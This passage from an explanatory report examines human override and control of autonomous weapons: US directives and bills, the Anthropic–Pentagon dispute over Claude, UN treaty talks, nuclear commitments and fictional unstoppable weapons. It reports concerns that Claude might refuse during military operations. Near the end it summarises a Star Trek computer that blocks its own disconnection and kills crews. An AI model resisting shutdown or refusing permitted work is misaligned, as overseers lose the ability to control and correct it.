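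Weapons must also stop, or contact an operator before continuing, if they can't finish an attack within the limits of time and place that their commander intended. A munition given 20 minutes to search one valley couldn't search for longer or move to another valley without contacting an operator. If jamming has cut its link, it must stop. Like any limit set in advance, this doesn't protect a milk tanker inside the valley that the munition misidentifies as a target.

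A Department of Defense directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, but it sets no maximum error rate. The stated aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, which doesn't mean minimizing risk by never firing. Officials must therefore decide what error rate is acceptable, and they face the same trade-off as an engineer who sets a detection threshold.

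The Pentagon requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Pentagon's research chief in the first and its acquisition chief in the second. They check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. In the second review, they also need proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review, so approval for open desert wouldn't automatically cover a city.

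Some weapons skip this senior review, though the rest of the directive still applies to them:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, such as a homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft.
- Supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks. An operator must be able to stop them, and they may select only objects as targets, not people.
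- Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, under the same two conditions.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The exemption for defensive weapons reflects how little time their crews have to react, but such weapons can still kill the wrong people. The Patriot system, which killed three allied airmen in 2003, appears to fit the exemption because an aircraft counts as an object even with a crew inside. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

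A weapon counts as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if its operator selects a specific target, such as a particular column of tanks, but not if the operator selects "any tank of this model." Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, but the armed forces field them as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy alone. Commanders need approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but they wouldn't have to change its hardware.

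It is hard to tell how strict the senior review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional research report that found no weapon known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had since. That month's revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the changes made the review easier to carry out without adding major new limits on the weapons.

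### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September. Officials were still working on the revision later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. The 2023 version therefore still appears to be in force.

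In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a quick rewrite could shorten testing or leave less room for human judgment. A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, suggests that officials don't always follow the Pentagon's existing guidance. The survey covered ten officials and ten military AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts.

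Ten projects out of more than 300 can't show how common these problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But Directive 3000.09 relies on monitoring to reveal when a weapon's surroundings have changed enough to need new tests, so a project without monitoring could miss the kind of shift that ruined the accuracy of Shaya's network.

### Bills in Congress

The directive is a policy, which the Pentagon can change without a vote. A Senate committee wants to put much of it into law through the annual defence bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that people would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets, and the Pentagon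 would have to collect data on failures and near misses. The Pentagon has requested a two-thirds budget cut for the office responsible for checking the tests.

That puts a human on the loop, so even this bill wouldn't require a human to approve each attack. Read literally, though, the bill would be hard to reconcile with a munition that has no radio link, which the Pentagon could approve under the directive after senior review.

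The House passed a different bill, 216 to 212, on 22 July 2026, which instructs the Pentagon to update its directive but leaves it more discretion than the Senate's does. The Senate's bill has been stuck since a procedural vote failed on 14 July. In mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill behind the Senate's language on autonomous weapons, is in line to chair the Armed Services Committee, so the language could return even if it fails this year.

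### Britain, Israel and Belgium

Under a policy it set out in 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry counts both live supervision and limits that people set in advance as involvement, so a British crew might be allowed to send out a munition that picks its own target on a road they have chosen. The policy may therefore be looser than its wording, which sounds stricter than the American rule. Ministers could relax it without a vote in Parliament.

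Israel has published no comparable directive. Its diplomats have told other states that human judgment will always be part of the process, and its military gave a similar assurance about the software it used in Gaza. These statements don't specify at which step a person must act or how much checking is enough, and they don't rule out the Israeli-made Harpy.

In a July 2018 resolution, Belgium's parliament asked the government to keep fully autonomous weapons out of the Belgian armed forces and support an international ban. The resolution is stricter than British or American policy, but it doesn't bind the government as a statute would. Belgian frigates carry an automated gun similar to Phalanx, so a ban's effect would depend on what counts as fully autonomous.

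### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also impose limits in their terms of sale. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. These terms allowed the military to use Claude in software that ranks targets for a person to approve, as it reportedly did in Iran.

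In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports that Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, and on 6 March it ordered staff to remove the company's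 products within 180 days.

The department's best argument is that an elected president should control the army, because voters can remove a president who fights a war badly but have no say over a software company. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed a brief for the government, argues that a supplier can't embed its product in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The department also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and get people killed. It had some evidence for this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, says Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield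 management and weapons development, which would make Claude useless to much of the arms industry. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two limits at the centre of the court cases.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows the weaknesses of its own product. Amodei wrote in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Image-recognition software does badly in unfamiliar surroundings, but language models may fail in other ways. An "any lawful use" rule also protects civilians less than it seems to, because neither the laws of war nor Directive 3000.09 clearly requires a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon is rewriting the directive. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court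 brief in which seventeen former officials warn that developers can't keep safety commitments if they can be blacklisted for any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes.

A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed more about who should have the final say over Claude's use than about any planned weapon. The department's argument is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even non-military business.

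Anthropic went to two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of the laws on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked the government's actions in late March | Left the designation in place on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, in August | For the department, by two votes to one, on 25 September |
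| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes, and Anthropic had none | No, a reasonable concern about the risk is enough |

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI. The judges in Washington had shown more sympathy for the department in April. They weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

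By the September ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send out updates. That standard is easy to meet, because almost every software supplier can update its product. The majority also had evidence of earlier refusals, though Anthropic had since resolved them. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute, like the other one, requires malicious intent.

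On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless it agrees, the designation stands, and contractors that use Claude in government work face legal risk. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, but on 20 November Michael said it no longer used Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

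### What other AI companies allow

Anthropic's competitors had already been loosening their limits. OpenAI dropped a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google withdrew a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard shortly before Anthropic refused it.

Within days of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. However, the contract language OpenAI published prohibits using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, the clause forbids little that the directive permits, and it would forbid even less if the department loosened the directive.

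OpenAI also argued that it supplies its models only through the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. This restriction is an obstacle for a munition that has lost its communications link, but it wouldn't prevent a model at headquarters from sending orders to weapons still in contact.

The Pentagon can switch suppliers if one company's terms are stricter than its rivals'. Anthropic's refusal therefore protects civilians only if its rivals keep similar limits, or if Claude can do something their models can't.

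### Nuclear launch

Governments have promised human control over nuclear weapons more readily than over conventional ones. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not contain the phrase "in the loop". Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year, and Britain separately promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024 Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

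They give up less by making this promise than they would by making a similar one about air defence. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and submarines at sea would survive to retaliate later, so a leader can wait for better information. A crew defending a ship may have only seconds. Nobody inspects whether governments keep these promises. The Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the American, British and French commitment also covers the information behind it. Petrov's case shows why that information matters, because a human who trusted the false warning could still have made a disastrous decision.

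Congress has so far adopted only a general principle. The defence act for 2025 states as US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The stalled Senate bill would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 proposal to ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president could still personally order a missile strike on targets that software had picked.

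## What have states agreed at the United Nations?

States have agreed on a non-binding text about human control of autonomous weapons, and on two more years of talks. They have not accepted a binding duty to keep a human override. They did most of this work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This mandate left open whether the instrument would be binding, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft.

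### From a ban to a list of measures

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The November 2024 version banned the use of autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

That ban does not appear in the 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* (2025) by the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). This version describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The ban would have made using a weapon with no human control wrong in itself. Because the later wording treats control as a means of complying with other rules, a state could argue that using a weapon without human control was not wrong if the use complied with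 those rules.

The December text lists measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure users can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- Prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
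- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" build in a mechanism by which it destroys, deactivates or neutralizes itself.
- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The deactivation measure comes closest to requiring an override, but it requires little. Because of the "and/or", a munition that nobody can contact would comply if a timer destroyed it after nine hours, even though it could hit a milk tanker in the first hour. The measure also concerns switching the weapon off, and a crew that can do that between attacks may still be unable to abort an attack in progress.

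Israel, Russia and the United States objected even to this in 2025, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. Russia called the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" subjective and said that it had no general relation to international law. The US said the phrase was new, wasn't a requirement of international humanitarian law, and meant different things to different states. The US was right that existing law contains no such phrase. But states were drafting elements of a possible new instrument, so the phrase's novelty was a better reason to define it than to drop it.

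By September 2026 the chair was proposing "control and human judgment" instead, so that "human" described only the judgment. Israel welcomed the change, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, because the old phrase could be read as requiring continuing human control of the weapon. Britain also supported it, and its delegate argued that human control is only one of the kinds of control that keep a weapon lawful, and that what matters is that humans make the legal judgments.

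Pakistan replied that "control" alone suggests a machine could control itself, when only people set the area, the duration and the target profile. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Belgium reminded the meeting that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise, since Belgium and many others had first asked for meaningful human control.

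### Ireland's proposal

The chair's draft of 1 September allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the anticipated effects of the attack that it would comply with IHL. A crew might check a road at dusk, find only military traffic, and release a munition to search the road until dawn. If buses full of refugees started using the road at midnight, the draft could be read as requiring nothing more of the crew, because it had already made its determination. Norway and Pakistan both objected to the draft for that reason.

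Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation. This wording comes from an automatic, unofficial UN transcript, but it is probably accurate because Singapore and Finland both read the phrase aloud in the same words.

Singapore objected that air defence leaves no time to intervene. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return and suggested deleting "throughout the operation of the system". Finland also said that an autonomous weapon's own software can abort at any point. That is too optimistic, because nothing would trigger an abort if the software had mistaken a bus for a launcher.

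Israel had serious concerns about Ireland's wording and objected even to the chair's milder version, because someone might read it as requiring a human determination each time the weapon is used. In Israel's view, people can also exercise judgment when they design the weapon, set its limits, plan the mission and activate it. Britain stressed the anticipated effects of an attack. In its account, people judge those effects, and armed forces then act on that judgment through "measures of control". This allows armed forces to build in control beforehand, but requires the judgment to lead to some action.

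The ICRC thought Ireland's proposal reflected its own standard of control over a weapon's effects. It shared New Zealand's concern that people should act on their determination as well as make it. Norway proposed amending Ireland's text to explicitly cover reassessment when circumstances change.

As Pakistan noted, the Irish text stated that it did not imply constant direct human control, so much of this argument concerned a demand Ireland hadn't made. The two sides did disagree about whether a weapon like the munition on the night road could be sent out for hours near civilians with no means of stopping it. Ireland's wording would make this hard to justify, while Israel's would permit it as long as the weapon's use complied with IHL.

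The United States proposed the wording closest to a duty to abort. Its delegate acknowledged Ireland's worry that a long time can pass between a person's judgment and the weapon's effects, and suggested adding measures, "to the extent feasible", to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. Unlike the December text, the US wording would cover an attack already under way. The qualifier weakens the proposal considerably, because the US said that intervening in a weapon's operation is sometimes not feasible.

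The Americans also disliked the requirement that people be able to deactivate a weapon "in a timely manner". They preferred wording about neutralizing it, where feasible, once it no longer serves the military purpose it was activated for. A munition that has just hit a milk tanker by mistake may still be useful for hunting launchers, so this wording alone would give nobody a reason to switch it off.

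States also disagreed about whether the measures were duties or suggestions. Israel wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate", and Australia refused any wording that required the measures in all circumstances. Bangladesh wanted clear obligations, and the ICRC said every measure on the list was already a minimum. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration, and that some of the measures required only that users be able to act, not that they do so. Norway praised the chair's opening sentence because it called the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording makes agreement easier, but it leaves each army to decide which of the measures it has to take.

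Belgium pointed out a smaller gap. The draft allowed a weapon to change its mission substantially if "a human" authorized it, and that could be an employee of the manufacturer. Belgium wanted the person to be someone operating the system.

### What survived the last night

The chair circulated a full draft report on 7 July and a revision on 3 September, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. When he presented the revision, he said he had removed a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to the UN transcript, he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

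On Friday 4 September the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom that treats a meeting running past midnight as still on the same day. Delegates adopted the report early on Saturday, and the chair later gave the date as Friday. The director of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told Reuters that the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours" (*States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*).

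Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", and lists what they removed. The following account draws on that list, the chair's explanations and other delegations' statements.

| Provision | Earlier drafts | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Kept as "control and human judgment" |
| Weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law kept |
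| Changes to the mission | Not without human intervention | Kept, for "material" changes |
| Deactivation | In a timely manner, and/or automatic | Not among the reported deletions |
| Number of attacks without further approval | One of the limits | Dropped from the chair's September draft |
| Types of target | Military objects only | Restriction dropped by July |
| Manufacture and transfer | States to refrain if lawful use is impossible | Removed on 3 September |
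| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Removed |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Required in the July draft | Removed |
| Design and development | Rules apply at these stages too | References removed |

States probably kept the deactivation measure in some form, since Human Rights Watch had asked them to and doesn't list it among the losses. But neither Human Rights Watch's account nor the chair's summary gives the final wording, which could be much weaker if it includes the American phrase "to the extent feasible". Neither document mentions Ireland's phrase about retaining the capacity to act, so there is no sign that states accepted it.

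Several deletions affect the errors that an override is meant to correct. A limit on the number of attacks would have made a munition stop for human approval after, say, three strikes, so one that mistook milk tankers for targets might not hit a fourth. Norway argued for the limit on those practical grounds, while Denmark welcomed its removal. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked states to restore the limit to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. A crew that sets limits in advance and can't intervene later also relies on predictability and reliability.

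Human Rights Watch says the final text covers only international humanitarian law, and no longer international law as a whole. The chair described the text slightly more broadly, as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The difference may be small, since Norway understood such wording to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

Before the adoption, Turkey stated how it interpreted the text, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase. It also said that a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has already authorized, including to navigate and protect itself. Turkey interpreted the word "must" in the text as restating only duties that each state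 already has.

This reading leaves the text with almost no legal effect, but it is hard to call wrong, because the text is non-binding. The text is mainly useful as a starting point for delegations that want a treaty. They can now cite a text on human control to which Russia, China, Israel and the United States raised no final objection.

### Which weapons the text covers

The agreed text applies to weapons that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator's intervention. The chair recorded the understanding that this depends on what a system can do rather than the purpose it was designed for. On that reading, the text would cover a drone whose software could choose and attack targets, even if an army described it as a surveillance aircraft.

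He also recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people behind the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation of tanks. If they give the weapon a class of target, such as all tanks, and it finds the individual targets itself, it is still an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's directive draws a similar line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

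China had earlier suggested a much narrower definition. In a 2018 position paper it listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2022 it applied them to a category it called unacceptable:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any time during the task.
3. Nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
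5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

China's proposal lists the lack of an off switch as the third characteristic of an unacceptable weapon, which makes overriding more central than it is in most Western texts. But China presented the five characteristics as a set, and few if any weapons have them all. A manufacturer could take a weapon out of the category by adding a stop command, even one that an enemy could jam or that arrived too late to prevent the strike. A Harpy might fall outside the category because it attacks only radars that transmit, so it doesn't strike regardless of target. A weapon that did kill regardless of target would already be illegal, because international humanitarian law forbids indiscriminate attacks.

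The definition also leaves out the most common problem, a weapon that somebody could stop in principle but nobody stops in time. It would not cover the *Gettysburg*'s missiles, or a munition that mistakes milk tankers for launchers but can be shut off with a deactivation code.

At the September 2026 session, China called human control a core element and supported the old word order. But it proposed only that developers incorporate "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities" as needed, explaining that some small weapons already deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. China also objected to limits on the scale, duration and area of an operation, arguing that armies can satisfy the law in different ways in different battles. These changes would let the developer decide whether a weapon needs a stop command.

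### Two more years of talks

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where member states review the treaty and decide on future work. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting in September, records recommendations that states endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how to continue.

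At that meeting Russia welcomed the report but said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It wanted a new mandate for the GGE as a forum for discussion, and thought each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria had already said that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything the group had left unresolved. According to Reuters, the United States, like Russia, favours national guidelines over binding international rules.

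Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Automated Decision Research. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states in support, including 66 CCW members. After the September session Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 CCW members. Seventy is about 55% of the CCW's 128 members, so a simple majority vote could have started negotiations.

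The Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama unsuccessfully proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, states instead agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding limits. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and advocacy groups described Russia as the main obstacle that week.

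The mandate leaves the legal form open. States could agree on a new CCW protocol, which would bind those that ratify it, on non-binding guidelines, or on neither. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted states to launch treaty negotiations by the end of 2026.

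Two more years of work on an instrument goes further than Russia had asked, since it wanted only a forum for discussion. But the GGE had just spent three years on a text without being allowed to prejudge what kind of instrument it would become. If the same states still disagree about that in 2028, they will face the same choice with more autonomous weapons already in service.

### Why one state can block a treaty

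The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that 70 others support. The threat to block the final result also gives opponents influence over every paragraph, which helps explain why the September text lost provisions that many states supported.

The consensus rule also has advantages. States that build autonomous weapons take part because they know the others can't outvote them, and rules they accept are more likely to affect what their armies do. Russia calls the CCW the best platform and says it would be counterproductive to discuss these weapons elsewhere. Britain also wants to keep the work there, because of the legal, military and technical expertise. Russia's preference is less persuasive, since Russia would lose its veto if the talks moved.

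The UN General Assembly has no such veto and can set up negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons. In autumn 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Such resolutions don't bind states, and voting for one doesn't necessarily mean supporting a treaty. Resolution 80/57, which the Assembly adopted in late 2025, only called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". A better measure of support for a treaty is the 76 states that have specifically asked for negotiations.

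Alternatively, a group of governments can invite others to negotiate outside the UN. Canada did this in 1996, after CCW members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them, and states finished the Mine Ban Treaty the following year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions in 2007, and a treaty followed in 2008. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters instead took the finished text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.

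A treaty made this way could include Ireland's wording, a limit on the number of attacks and a ban on targeting people. It would bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both the mine and the cluster munition treaties. Even so, members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, so such a treaty can achieve a lot without the largest armies. But its protection is weakest when states feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

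Limits on autonomous weapons would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines. Inspectors can count mines and watch a state destroy them, but two drones may differ only in their software, so that one waits for an operator's approval before attacking and the other does not. An army could remove the approval requirement with a software update after an inspection.

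## In fiction, is an unstoppable weapon destroyed or persuaded?

Many films and television episodes begin with a weapon already on its way and its owners discovering that they can't call it off. They can destroy it, which usually kills people, or try to persuade it to stop. These stories explore what people can do once an override has failed, which the UN drafts hardly mention, but the stories aren't evidence of how real weapons behave.

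### A recall that fails, and one left out on purpose

In *Fail-Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, an equipment fault sends a group of American bombers an order to attack Moscow. Soviet jamming stops the crews from checking the order. When the president reaches the lead pilot by radio, the pilot has already passed the point after which he must ignore spoken orders, because an enemy could imitate the president's voice. In the film, the pilot's wife also pleads with him, but he flies on. The president helps the Soviets shoot down his own planes, but one gets through. The president then has an American bomber destroy New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack on Moscow was an accident.

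The pilot's rule is sensible, because without it an enemy could turn back an attack by impersonating someone with the authority to recall it. But there is no message he would accept. In Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, also from 1964, the bombers can be recalled. A deranged general sends them to attack the Soviet Union, and their radios accept only messages that start with a three-letter code. The general kills himself without revealing the code, but another officer works it out from his doodles. The recall reaches every surviving bomber except one, because a missile has wrecked its radio.

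That bomber's attack sets off the Doomsday Machine, a Soviet device that will cover the Earth in radioactive fallout if anyone bombs the Soviet Union. Its designers deliberately ruled out an override by making the machine go off if anyone tries to disarm it. Their reasoning comes from real deterrence theory. Once an attack has destroyed a country's cities, its leaders gain nothing by destroying the attacker's. An attacker who expects them to realise this may doubt their threat to retaliate, or strike and then offer terms. A machine that nobody can switch off removes that doubt, because the leaders can no longer choose to hold back or accept the attacker's terms.

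However, a threat of retaliation can deter an attacker without being certain. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 unit from a strike that went unanswered and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. The attacker does better to hold back if the chance of retaliation is above about 1%. A human leader who might retaliate is therefore nearly as good a deterrent as a machine that certainly will, unless the attacker can kill the leader first. The machine could also go off by mistake. If the chance of that is 1% each year, the chance that it happens within 40 years is about one in three. The American strategist Herman Kahn rejected the doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), partly because nobody could control it.

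In the film, the machine also fails as a deterrent because the Soviets haven't announced it yet. A secret machine can't frighten anyone.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built a similar system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, and kept it secret. It entered service in January 1985. A radio interview carried by KPBS (2009) described it as "a doomsday machine of sorts" and compared it with Kubrick's. The comparison is only partly right, because Perimeter seems to leave the final decision to people.

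The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it works after long conversations with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces who helped develop it:

1. Perimeter stays mostly dormant until a senior official switches it on during a crisis.
2. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If it detects one, it checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and there are no further signs of attack for a period of probably 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
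4. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

The duty officers can then launch small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Former Soviet officials have contradicted one another about whether the system could launch without a human order. In 1992 one general said it would launch everything automatically, while another said the leadership had considered an automatic trigger and found it too dangerous. Later researchers, including Pavel Podvig and David Hoffman, concluded that people had to give the final order. On their account a human stays in the loop, but the officers in the bunker would know little more than that the sensors had registered an explosion and that nobody was answering. If a Soviet warhead had exploded by accident during a crisis and cut the lines to Moscow, the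 officers could have seen much the same signs.

Even so, Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely. The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* is meant to deter the enemy. Thompson, quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), accepts that the Soviets were secretive and feared the Americans would disable Perimeter if they knew about it, but thinks they also built it "to deter themselves". A leader who received a warning like the one Petrov rejected might have only minutes before missiles hit the Kremlin. He would have to launch immediately or risk losing the chance to retaliate, unless he had Perimeter, which he could switch on and wait. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions, so nobody would launch.

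This argument works even if the enemy has never heard of Perimeter, but the leader has to trust the system enough to wait. The argument comes largely from people who worked on Perimeter. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson told former CIA director James Woolsey about the system, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been more sensible than that. Thompson told ABC that Perimeter was still in place in 2009, though on lower alert, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it still worked. The system is no longer much of a secret. In 2025, former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in an online exchange with Donald Trump, who said he had moved two nuclear submarines in response.

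### Four machines that can argue

In "The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, the weapon can hold a conversation. It is a computer called M-5 that takes over the starship *Enterprise* for a trial. It destroys an uncrewed freighter, blocks every attempt to disconnect it, and then attacks four friendly ships at full power during an exercise. It kills 53 people on one ship and everyone aboard another. The commander of the exercise, Wesley, assumes that Captain Kirk is responsible and gets permission to destroy the *Enterprise*.

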